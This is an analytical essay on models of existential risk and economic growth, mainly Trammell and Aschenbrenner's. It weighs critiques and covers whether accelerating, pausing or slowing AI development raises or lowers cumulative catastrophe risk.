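If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any yearly risk of catastrophe, that risk lasts for ever. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent within 10,000. Returning to older technology would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would end in catastrophe.

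Growth doesn't guarantee survival either, because the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough for cumulative risk, its sum over all future years, to stay finite. If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration can make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology doubles in a century and then keeps rising by the same amount each century, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain. If technology instead reaches four times its starting level after one century and nine times after two, and continues in that pattern, cumulative risk is 1 and humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

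People disagree about how much safer halting growth would make the next century. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 per cent chance of a man-made catastrophe within 100 years, and thought that stopping growth would cut this to between 0.3 and 4 per cent. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technology that does not exist yet. He guessed that a halt would lower the present hazard only from 1 to 0.8 per cent a century, because most of that hazard comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles.

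Both could be right, because a halt might barely change today's danger and still avoid a much larger one later in the century. If a halt kept the risk at 0.8 per cent a century, catastrophe would eventually be inevitable, but humanity would last another 12,500 years on average.

The argument is also much weaker against a short pause than against permanent stagnation. Stopping all technology for one year at an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent adds 0.1 percentage points to cumulative risk. If the pause reduced some other danger by more than that, total risk would fall.

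### Why richer societies give up more for safety

The first step gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. If progress has made the world more dangerous so far, it may simply continue to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that people keep, so that they consume A × x. They give up the rest to be safer, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

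hazard = constant × A^a × x^b

Under the model's assumptions, a is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. The model's b is assumed to be greater than 1, so safety has diminishing returns. With b at 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19 per cent of the original hazard, but going from half of consumption to four-tenths removes only 9 per cent of it.

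The most important assumption is that b is greater than a, which means that people can always become safer by holding consumption steady and putting all gains from new technology into safety. In the paper's example, a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling technology while consumption stays the same halves the hazard. If b were no greater than a, catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero.

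The planner keeps giving up consumption until the last 1 per cent costs as much as the safety it buys. The cost in utility is proportional to C^(1 - gamma), where C is consumption. The hazard falls by b per cent, which saves that share of the hazard times v, the present value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The two sides balance when

C^(1 - gamma) = b × hazard × v

In a poor society, the left side is larger even when nobody gives up any consumption, so people spend nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. If gamma is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer. With gamma at 1.5, for example, quadrupling consumption halves it. The future also becomes more valuable, so v rises. At some point safety becomes worth buying, and the hazard starts to fall.

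Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to value clean air more than extra income. The mechanism resembles the one in Jones's stopping rule, where the value of a year of life rises with wealth.

Expecting faster growth also makes people safer before they become richer, because it raises v immediately. People who expect to be richer may save less, but they have more reason to stay alive.

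In the basic model, the hazard rises only while people spend nothing on safety, which is unrealistic. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think people gave up much more than this for safety, since regulation also reduces consumption. They note that a small change to the hazard formula would let safety spending and the hazard rise together for a time, without changing the model's long-run results.

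### Why survival depends on gamma

Rearranging the planner's condition gives the hazard rate once people have started paying for safety:

hazard = C^(1 - gamma) / (b × v)

If gamma is greater than 1, the numerator shrinks exponentially as consumption grows. Utility has an upper limit, so v does too, and the hazard falls exponentially. The total hazard over time therefore stays finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving forever.

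If gamma is exactly 1, the numerator stays constant while v grows steadily. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival. If gamma is below 1, v grows as fast as the numerator and the hazard settles at a constant level. Long-run survival therefore requires gamma to exceed 1.

This condition does not depend on the discount rate. However impatient the planner is, people eventually become rich enough to drive the hazard towards zero, although the danger along the way is greater when the planner is more impatient.

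Most estimates of gamma from asset prices and working hours are above 1, according to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. Trammell's later work on new products makes the long-run outcome harder to predict. New goods can keep extra money valuable, which makes people less willing to give it up for safety, but they can also make life better, which gives people more to protect.

Acceleration can do harm if gamma is below 1. With gamma at 0.5 and the other values in the paper's example, growth moves the hazard towards 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would last about 200 years on average. If growth stopped now and the hazard stayed at today's assumed 0.1 per cent, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but most people would care about the extra 800 years.

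Growth also has to remain fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology that grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. With the values in their example, survival is possible only if the exponent is greater than five.

### A simulated path

For their main simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set growth at 2 per cent a year, the planner's discount rate at 2 per cent and gamma at 1.5. They chose a hazard of about 0.1 per cent today, and they set the remaining numbers so that it peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is then about 65 per cent. Solving their equations gives this path, with consumption measured against today's:

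| Years from now | Possible consumption | Share kept | Actual consumption | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 54% | 2.4 | 0.14% |
| 125 | 12 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 8% | 7.6 | 0.07% |

After 75 years, people give up almost half of what they could consume. They are still more than twice as rich as today, because technological growth more than offsets the sacrifice.

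Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. Possible consumption rises by 22 per cent, people skip ten years of danger, and cumulative risk falls by 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain appears only over a very long period. The jump brings the most dangerous years closer, so over a shorter period it makes a catastrophe more likely. The same equations give these chances of catastrophe:

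| Period counted | Without the jump | With the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 50 years | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 years | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 200 years | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| For ever | 35% | 34% |

In this model, the jump makes the world more dangerous for anyone who looks less than a century ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. The safety argument for speed therefore applies only to patient people, and a president with four years in office, or a founder who cares only about living another 40, cannot use it. They might still want the jump because it would make them richer.

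### Growth as a substitute for patience

People who worry about the distant future often argue for a lower discount rate, as Stern and Ramsey did. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that raising the level of technology affects safety policy much as lowering the discount rate does.

Once people are paying for safety, the share of consumption they give up depends on A^(a + gamma - 1) × v, where A is the level of technology. In the long run, v approaches 1 / (rho × (gamma - 1)), where rho is the planner's discount rate, so halving the discount rate doubles the long-run value of v. Better technology also raises the product. With the values in the simulation, halving the discount rate from 2 to 1 per cent increases the share given up as much as a 59 per cent rise in technology, which takes about 23 years of growth.

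They also describe better technology and greater patience as having similar effects on survival, but in their own example patience has a much larger effect. Better technology makes people spend more on safety, but it also creates more danger. Doubling technology cuts the hazard by 13 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for halving the discount rate. Doubling technology today would raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 69 per cent, while halving the discount rate would raise it to about 78 per cent.

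The case for growth is that making people more patient may be harder than growing the economy. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft cites evidence from financial markets that people's pure time preference is 2 to 5 per cent a year. He argues that even perfectly designed institutions can do only as much for the future as an impatient public will accept. Growth makes that public care more about survival, even if people discount the future as much as before. His model also implies that some of the past century's rise in danger might be what an impatient but well-informed public would have chosen, rather than a failure of government.

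### The first model and its bleaker numbers

Aschenbrenner's first model, which most of the early criticism concerns, has two kinds of goods. Consumption goods, C, create danger and safety goods, H, reduce it:

hazard = constant × C^e / H^b

Workers and scientists can move between the two sectors. If e is greater than b, an economy that doubles both kinds of output becomes more dangerous. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, e is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so doubling both raises the hazard by 7 per cent. A society that always devoted the same share of its people to safety would eventually destroy itself, but one that kept moving people into safety work, as an optimal planner would, could survive.

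The chance of survival in this simulation is 19.3 per cent. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year for 30 years instead of 1 per cent, the economy grows faster and the chance rises to 20.8 per cent. An observer might see only extra danger for hundreds of years, because the benefit comes after the peak.

Both simulations start from a hazard of about 0.1 per cent today and use the same gamma and discount rate, but the chance of survival is 19 per cent in one and 65 per cent in the other. Neither figure is a forecast. They differ because the simulations make different assumptions about how technology, danger and safety will interact over centuries, and there is almost no evidence about that interaction.

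In some versions of the 2019 model, catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. This happens if (e - b)/b is larger than a measure of how productive research is, which Aschenbrenner puts between 0.5 and 2. In his simulation (e - b)/b is 0.33. If e were 0.5 instead of 0.4, it would be 0.67, and catastrophe would be certain if research productivity were at the low end of his range. He found this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside because no policy would make a difference.

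### Whether the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity is powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to be safe. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asks why anyone should believe this period will end.

The value of reducing risk this century depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent in every century, for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because a catastrophe will probably happen in a later century anyway. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries before falling, the cut is worth about 27 centuries.

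People who think the danger is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad replies that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. He thinks Aschenbrenner's model is probably the best argument that the danger will fall, but he raises several doubts about the 2020 version.

One limitation is that consumption drives the danger in that model. This fits climate change, since people burn fuel in order to consume, but it fits engineered pandemics and rogue AI much less well, because those dangers grow with what people know how to do. Results about consumption may not carry over if technology itself is the threat, particularly since the safety sector also uses technology.

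Thorstad also doubts that moving people into safety work always makes the world safer. With current technology, no amount of labour can stop a large asteroid. Humanity would need to learn how to deflect one, but Ord and others fear that somebody could use that knowledge to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, Thorstad questions whether real societies would spend as much on safety as the model's planner does.

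In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that their new model withstands the criticism. They also agree with him that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it.

The new model addresses the point about consumption by including technology directly in the hazard formula, where it makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. Safety also no longer depends on inventing safety technology, because people can decline to use dangerous technology.

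The reply is less convincing on whether giving up consumption always works. The hazard formula implies that people can bring the danger from any technology as close to zero as they like by keeping a small enough share of what it could produce. That is plausible for a dangerous factory, which a government can close, but less so for a pathogen recipe, which stays dangerous once enough people know it. Thorstad can still doubt that b is greater than a, and no one has measured either number. The model also still assumes that the planner has good judgment, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge.

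If the assumptions hold, the model produces a time of perils of roughly the size that Thorstad's opponents need. The hazard declines gradually, taking about 1,800 years in the simulation to fall to 0.01 per cent a century. But the chance of surviving the whole period is 65 per cent, about the same as the chance of surviving two centuries with a 20 per cent risk in each.

### A peak too high to cross

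A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised a different objection, with AGI in mind. If the world is still fairly safe and a high enough peak in risk lies ahead, stagnation might be better than trying to get past it.

In the models, getting past the peak in risk always gives humanity a better chance of survival in the very long run, because stagnation leaves no chance of surviving for ever. But that advantage can take many thousands of years to appear. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01 per cent a year, and that advancing means a century with a cumulative hazard of 2, followed by perfect safety. Humanity then has a 14 per cent chance of surviving if it advances. If it stood still, its chance of survival would take 20,000 years to fall that low.

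The better choice depends on the discount rate. If each year of survival has the same value and the dangerous century itself is not counted, advancing is worth 0.135/r and standing still is worth 1/(r + 0.0001). Advancing is then better only if r is below 0.0016 per cent a year, about a sixtieth of the Stern Review's rate. If progress made later life much better, advancing would also be better at somewhat higher rates. Still, almost anyone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate should choose to stand still rather than go through a century this dangerous.

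To avoid the choice, the commenter also suggested flattening the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would agree. They write that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Learning what is dangerous

The planner in the growth models knows how dangerous every level of technology is before reaching it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what changes when people have to find out. They can learn by using a technology more widely, which may do irreversible harm. They can also learn by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear, but waiting delays the benefits.

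Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that decides how fast to expand a technology. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period, and loosening or tightening the cap as evidence comes in. Expanding slowly preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives.

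The growth models leave out this reason for going slowly. The reason does not refute the models, because waiting still makes people less safe when they already face a danger. But a slower pace can be valuable even when it gives nobody extra time for safety research, and it is most valuable when people know least about what comes next.

### The safest speed

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. In the December 2025 revision, they reframe the result by asking which growth rate minimises total risk, and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. Above it, people face the kind of trade-off Jones describes between consumption and safety.

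The change matters because it allows for the possibility that progress is too fast. According to a passage from the revision in the business newsletter 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), the safest rate of progress can be finite if faster progress makes the advances themselves more dangerous (step risk). The safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

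Suppose that at today's speed, existing technology contributes 0.20 to cumulative risk and the danger of hurrying contributes 0.05. Going s times as fast divides the 0.20 by s, and suppose it also multiplies the 0.05 by s. The safest speed is then twice today's, which lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20. At four times today's speed, the total is back to 0.25. If the two contributions were swapped, the safest speed would be half of today's.

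If the safest rate is positive, permanent stagnation is not the safest policy. This alone is not a reason to speed up, because the world could already be moving faster than the safest rate.

Some readers have drawn much stronger conclusions. 2PM takes the revision to show that pausing technology merely lengthens people's exposure to danger, and advises executives that risk "is outrun". *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, used the 2024 version to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. It reasoned that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time at risk. This holds only if the danger comes from the time spent on each step rather than from taking the steps badly.

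## Whether the growth models fit AI

AI may violate three assumptions of the growth models. The models treat technology as a single thing that advances along one path, and they assume that a planner pays for safety on everyone's behalf. Their main result, that faster progress lowers total risk, also assumes that danger comes from the time people spend at each level of technology.

### Danger from each advance

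A reader of Aschenbrenner's forum post compared the problem to walking or running in the rain. State risk is like falling rain, and a runner stays drier because less of it falls during the trip. Step risk is like drops hanging motionless in the air, and a runner would hit as many of them as a walker.

Trammell agreed in the comments that danger also comes from "experiments that might go wrong", which the 2019 model left out. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner added the speed of progress to their hazard formula:

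hazard = constant × A^a × (dA/dt)^z × x^b

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The new exponent, z, measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. If z is 0, all the danger is state risk.

Suppose first that nobody responds to the danger, so x stays fixed. Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the time it takes to cross any range of technology. It therefore multiplies the cumulative risk of crossing that range by 2^(z - 1). The table applies this to a range that carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe at the original speed.

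| z | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |

Acceleration raises total risk if z is above 1 and lowers it if z is below 1. If z is exactly 1, each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put Jones's model of AI in this category, along with his earlier "Russian roulette" model of dangerous research. Bostrom's urn also fits, because each invention is a ball drawn from the urn, a black ball destroys civilisation, and drawing faster does not add black balls.

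For AI, z is probably above 1, though nobody has measured it. A developer that trains its next system before anyone understands the last one misses any warning signs the last one could have shown. When several systems arrive together, the same few people also have to test them all. The main counterargument is that one good safety method might protect against many systems at once.

A planner who responds to the danger can change the result. Once people are already giving up consumption for safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk if

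z < 1 + b / (gamma - 1)

With b at 2 and gamma at 1.5, as in the paper's main simulation, the limit is 5. If z is 2 and progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard would quadruple without any response. But the planner cuts consumption by 43 per cent, so the hazard rises by only about a third. Crossing the range takes half as long, so the total risk of crossing it falls by about a third.

This works because a single sacrifice protects against everything that happens at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against any number of biological experiments, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety work includes both measures that cover many activities at once and measures that must be repeated for each one.

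The higher limit also applies only once people have started making sacrifices. Before then, nobody responds to a small acceleration, and the limit is 1. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of GDP, so AI seems much closer to the earlier stage. Regulation is also a sacrifice, but governments have not yet restrained AI development by anywhere near 43 per cent.

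If all the danger is step risk, a complete halt is the safest policy because it avoids every later step. Slowing down only changes the risk of each step, and if z is 1, it leaves that risk unchanged.

### What an earlier future is worth

Changing the speed of progress can do harm even if it leaves the total risk unchanged. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines bringing all of humanity's progress forward by a year. If something unrelated to progress will end humanity on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced level they ever reach. But if progress itself will cause the end, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year of existence.

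Ord concludes that the general case for advancing progress depends on something we know very little about. He suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

The argument matters for AI because a fatal system could be one of those steps. If developers will build it once technology reaches a certain level, and reaching that level would take 50 years at the current pace, then doubling the speed of progress would make humanity lose 25 years without changing the probability of catastrophe. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Ord also recognises the state-risk argument for speed, so he does not simply oppose going faster.

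### Speeding up AI alone

The acceleration result requires everything that affects the danger to move forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of what can go wrong otherwise. Let

hazard = A × x, where A = (1 + t)^k and x = 1 / (1 + t)^2

Here x is an index of safety policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Cumulative risk is 1/(1 - k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, that chance falls to zero.

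A single leap is also harmful in this example. Suppose technology is twice as advanced at every date, but the timing of safety measures doesn't change. Cumulative risk doubles from 2 to 4, and the chance of survival falls from 14 to 2 per cent. In the main growth model, however, a permanent leap makes people safer in the long run because safety policy also comes earlier.

Buying more chips for capability research looks like this sort of uneven acceleration, because it does not by itself make legislatures pass laws faster or help inspectors agree on what to measure. AI could speed up some protective work, including safety research, but the growth models are no reason to assume that it would speed up all such work equally.

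The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in 20, with a 1 per cent hazard in the years between.

| What people speed up | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.5% |
| Both, to twice the speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |
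| Only the dangerous capability | Year 5 | Year 20 | 13.9% |
| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |

The second row is the growth models' case for speed, the third is the worry about AI, and the last is the case for speeding up protective technologies first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this last case, writing that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

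With AI, the same system may provide both the danger and the defence. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders. Policy can still affect who gets to use it first, but separating the danger from the defence is harder than separating pathogens from vaccines.

Even ordinary economic growth might favour unsafe AGI over safe AGI. A list of questions under Aschenbrenner's forum post cited two arguments for this. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, argued that safe AGI is harder to build and gets less effort, so slower growth would give people more time to work on safety. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and that unsafe AGI benefits more from extra computing power.

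Another commenter replied that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, so extra time may be worth little to a world that is poor and reckless. This is a reasonable objection to slowing the whole economy, but a weaker one to slowing only AI capabilities, since the rest of the economy could keep growing and funding safety research.

### Safety research that takes time

In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, safety knowledge builds up with the calendar, so a pause gives it time to grow. If the laboratory afterwards follows the same development path it would have followed anyway, a short pause lowers total risk when

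learning rate × danger still ahead > danger of waiting

At the start of the takeoff, the cumulative risk still ahead is 1.39. Learning lowers it by 8.6 per cent a month, so a month's pause reduces it by 0.119. Keeping the present system in use for that month adds only about 0.002.

The learning rate that a pause needs rises steeply as systems become more dangerous. These figures follow from Gan's formulas for an 18-month takeoff:

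| When the pause starts | Learning rate needed to lower risk |
|---|---|
| At once | 0.2% a month |
| Month 12 | 1.4% a month |
| Month 15 | 4.9% a month |
| Month 17 | 28% a month |

An immediate pause would therefore lower risk even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. A pause in month 17 would raise risk, because the present system is already very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains. The rates needed for a pause to lower risk don't depend on how dangerous AI is overall. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent instead of 75, both sides of the condition would shrink in the same proportion.

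These results depend on when the danger comes. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If it were spread evenly over the whole period, an immediate pause would need a learning rate of 2.8 per cent a month, which is still well below 8.6 per cent but no longer trivial.

Gan chose the 8.6 per cent figure so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, the AI Futures Project's guess about what a strict system of safety assessments would achieve. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that a pause would work that well.

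If researchers learn nothing from safety research, slowing the takeoff usually makes catastrophe more likely. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power, so that the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. Without any learning, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 per cent. A rule requiring laboratories to do their research with 21-month-old models raises it to about 92 per cent, because most of the delay comes near the end of the takeoff, when the systems are most dangerous.

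An early pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything during it, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75 to about 70 per cent this way. Here the growth models' argument for spending less time at dangerous levels supports a pause. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8.

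This result assumes that step risk is proportional to speed (z = 1). If z is higher, the burst of progress after the pause could add danger. People who think fast AI progress is especially risky therefore have reason to worry about pauses that let unused computing power accumulate, and to want a limit on speed afterwards as well.

Gan tests whether a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research should start immediately or wait for stronger models, from which researchers could learn more. Pausing immediately remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete over the takeoff, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

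Gan also compares policies under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Pauses that move computing power to safety early lower the probability of catastrophe by between 21 and 68 percentage points. The effect of a ceiling on monthly risk, which tends to delay development late, ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. So early delay looks fairly robust if safety research achieves something, but the effect of late delay is much less certain.

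### When nobody can buy safety for everyone

In the growth models, danger eventually falls because a planner gives up consumption to reduce it, but real governments and companies each control only part of the danger. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post was less worried about underinvestment in safety than about competition between states, which could "really change things".

The 2024 model can show how much this matters. Suppose several equal countries each create an equal share of the danger, and each cares only about its own people. With three countries, each bears the full cost of its own safety measures but counts only a third of their benefit. In the planner's condition, the value of the future is therefore divided by three. With the other numbers from the main simulation unchanged, solving the model gives:

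| Number of countries | Years until they start paying for safety | Highest yearly hazard | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 3 | 61 | 0.37% | 39% |
| 10 | 105 | 0.89% | 10% |

In this version of the model, dividing control among countries makes the world far more dangerous, but the hazard eventually falls. Faster progress still lowers total risk, because countries that jump ten years ahead skip ten years of danger, however many countries there are. The lack of a planner is a serious objection to the models' optimistic conclusions about survival, but it does not by itself show that acceleration is harmful.

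The result changes if nobody ever spends money on safety. The hazard then keeps rising with technology, and catastrophe is eventually certain. In the same simulation, it has an even chance of happening within 132 years, and a ten-year leap in technology shortens that to 122 years. This is Ord's second case, in which progress makes the end come sooner.

Competition does the most damage when there is also step risk. A planner who sees progress speed up spends more on safety, which is why the limit on z can be as high as 5. Rivals in a race may not respond at all, and the limit then falls to 1. They may even respond in the wrong direction. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept the same pace. But they devote more computing power to capability research,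 so the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting richer and safer sooner. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

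An AI race could plausibly be a failure of that kind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical matters. According to Gan, in their model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. A failure could matter without lasting for centuries, because a catastrophe during the race would leave no time to correct it.

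AI competitors might eventually stop racing if racing makes them rich enough, according to Currie's (2026) draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*. The outcome is still often worse than what a planner would choose, but it improves when the competitors trust each other or when the leader is far ahead.

But an AI takeoff may be too short for wealth to make much difference. Even if consumption grew by 30 per cent a year, it would rise by only 48 per cent in 18 months. With gamma at 1.5, that would make people about 22 per cent more willing to give up a given share of consumption for safety. In the growth simulation, the big sacrifices for safety come after most of a century. Similarly, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post argued that the long-term benefits of growth never arrive if AI settles humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years.

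Aschenbrenner himself was open to the idea that money spent directly on safety might do more good than faster growth. He noted that a year of extra growth leaves people permanently richer, and so more willing to pay for safety, whereas safety spending may help only temporarily. Research that permanently improves safety would not have this disadvantage.

### The dangers of waiting

Defenders of speed reply that waiting is not safe either. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an EA Forum post, collects several warnings about stopping AI. Sam Altman wrote that people must either make AGI go well or wait for an asteroid to hit. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated a more than 50 per cent chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in severe decline within a century.

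Natural extinction risks, such as asteroids, are a poor reason to hurry AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. At that rate, waiting ten years for safer AI would add a risk of at most about 0.001 per cent.

Man-made dangers matter more. If advanced AI would eliminate the risk of 1 per cent a century that Trammell supposed for today's technology, delaying it by ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. On Alexander's figure of 50 per cent a century, the same delay would add about 6.7 percentage points. Anyone who accepts that figure and thinks the risk from AI is only 5 per cent should oppose the delay, because even safety research that removed all the risk from AI would not make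 up for it.

But Alexander's figure includes outcomes much less final than extinction, so it overstates the harm of waiting by the standard used here. The *Muddling along* post also questions whether a world without AGI would go so badly. It compares AGI with nuclear power, which regulation probably held back in the United States for 45 years. This probably slowed economic growth, but other industries kept the economy growing and nothing catastrophic happened.

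*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, uses nuclear power to argue that holding back one technology does not stop other things from changing, and that what replaces it may be worse. Opponents delayed nuclear power, but people still wanted as much energy, so power companies burned more coal. The example is a reason to ask what people would do instead of building advanced AI, but it does not show that the alternative would be as dangerous.

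Enforcing a delay also has risks. The AI researcher Nora Belrose fears that a world government strong enough to ban AGI would make permanent tyranny much more likely. According to *Faster, please!*, Aschenbrenner also worries about authoritarian control, especially if China builds superintelligence first. His worry is mainly a reason to care who leads, and it doesn't support speeding up every country equally. Belrose's concern applies more strongly to a permanent worldwide ban than to a limited pause that a few governments could verify.

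Trammell and Aschenbrenner support safety measures that are well targeted and do little harm to general technological progress. Whether slowing AI qualifies depends on how much other progress would rely on AI. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as an example of opposition to heavy AI regulation, and note that it could be read as saying people should never sacrifice much consumption for safety. If that view is right, they write, it is "not for reasons presented in this paper".
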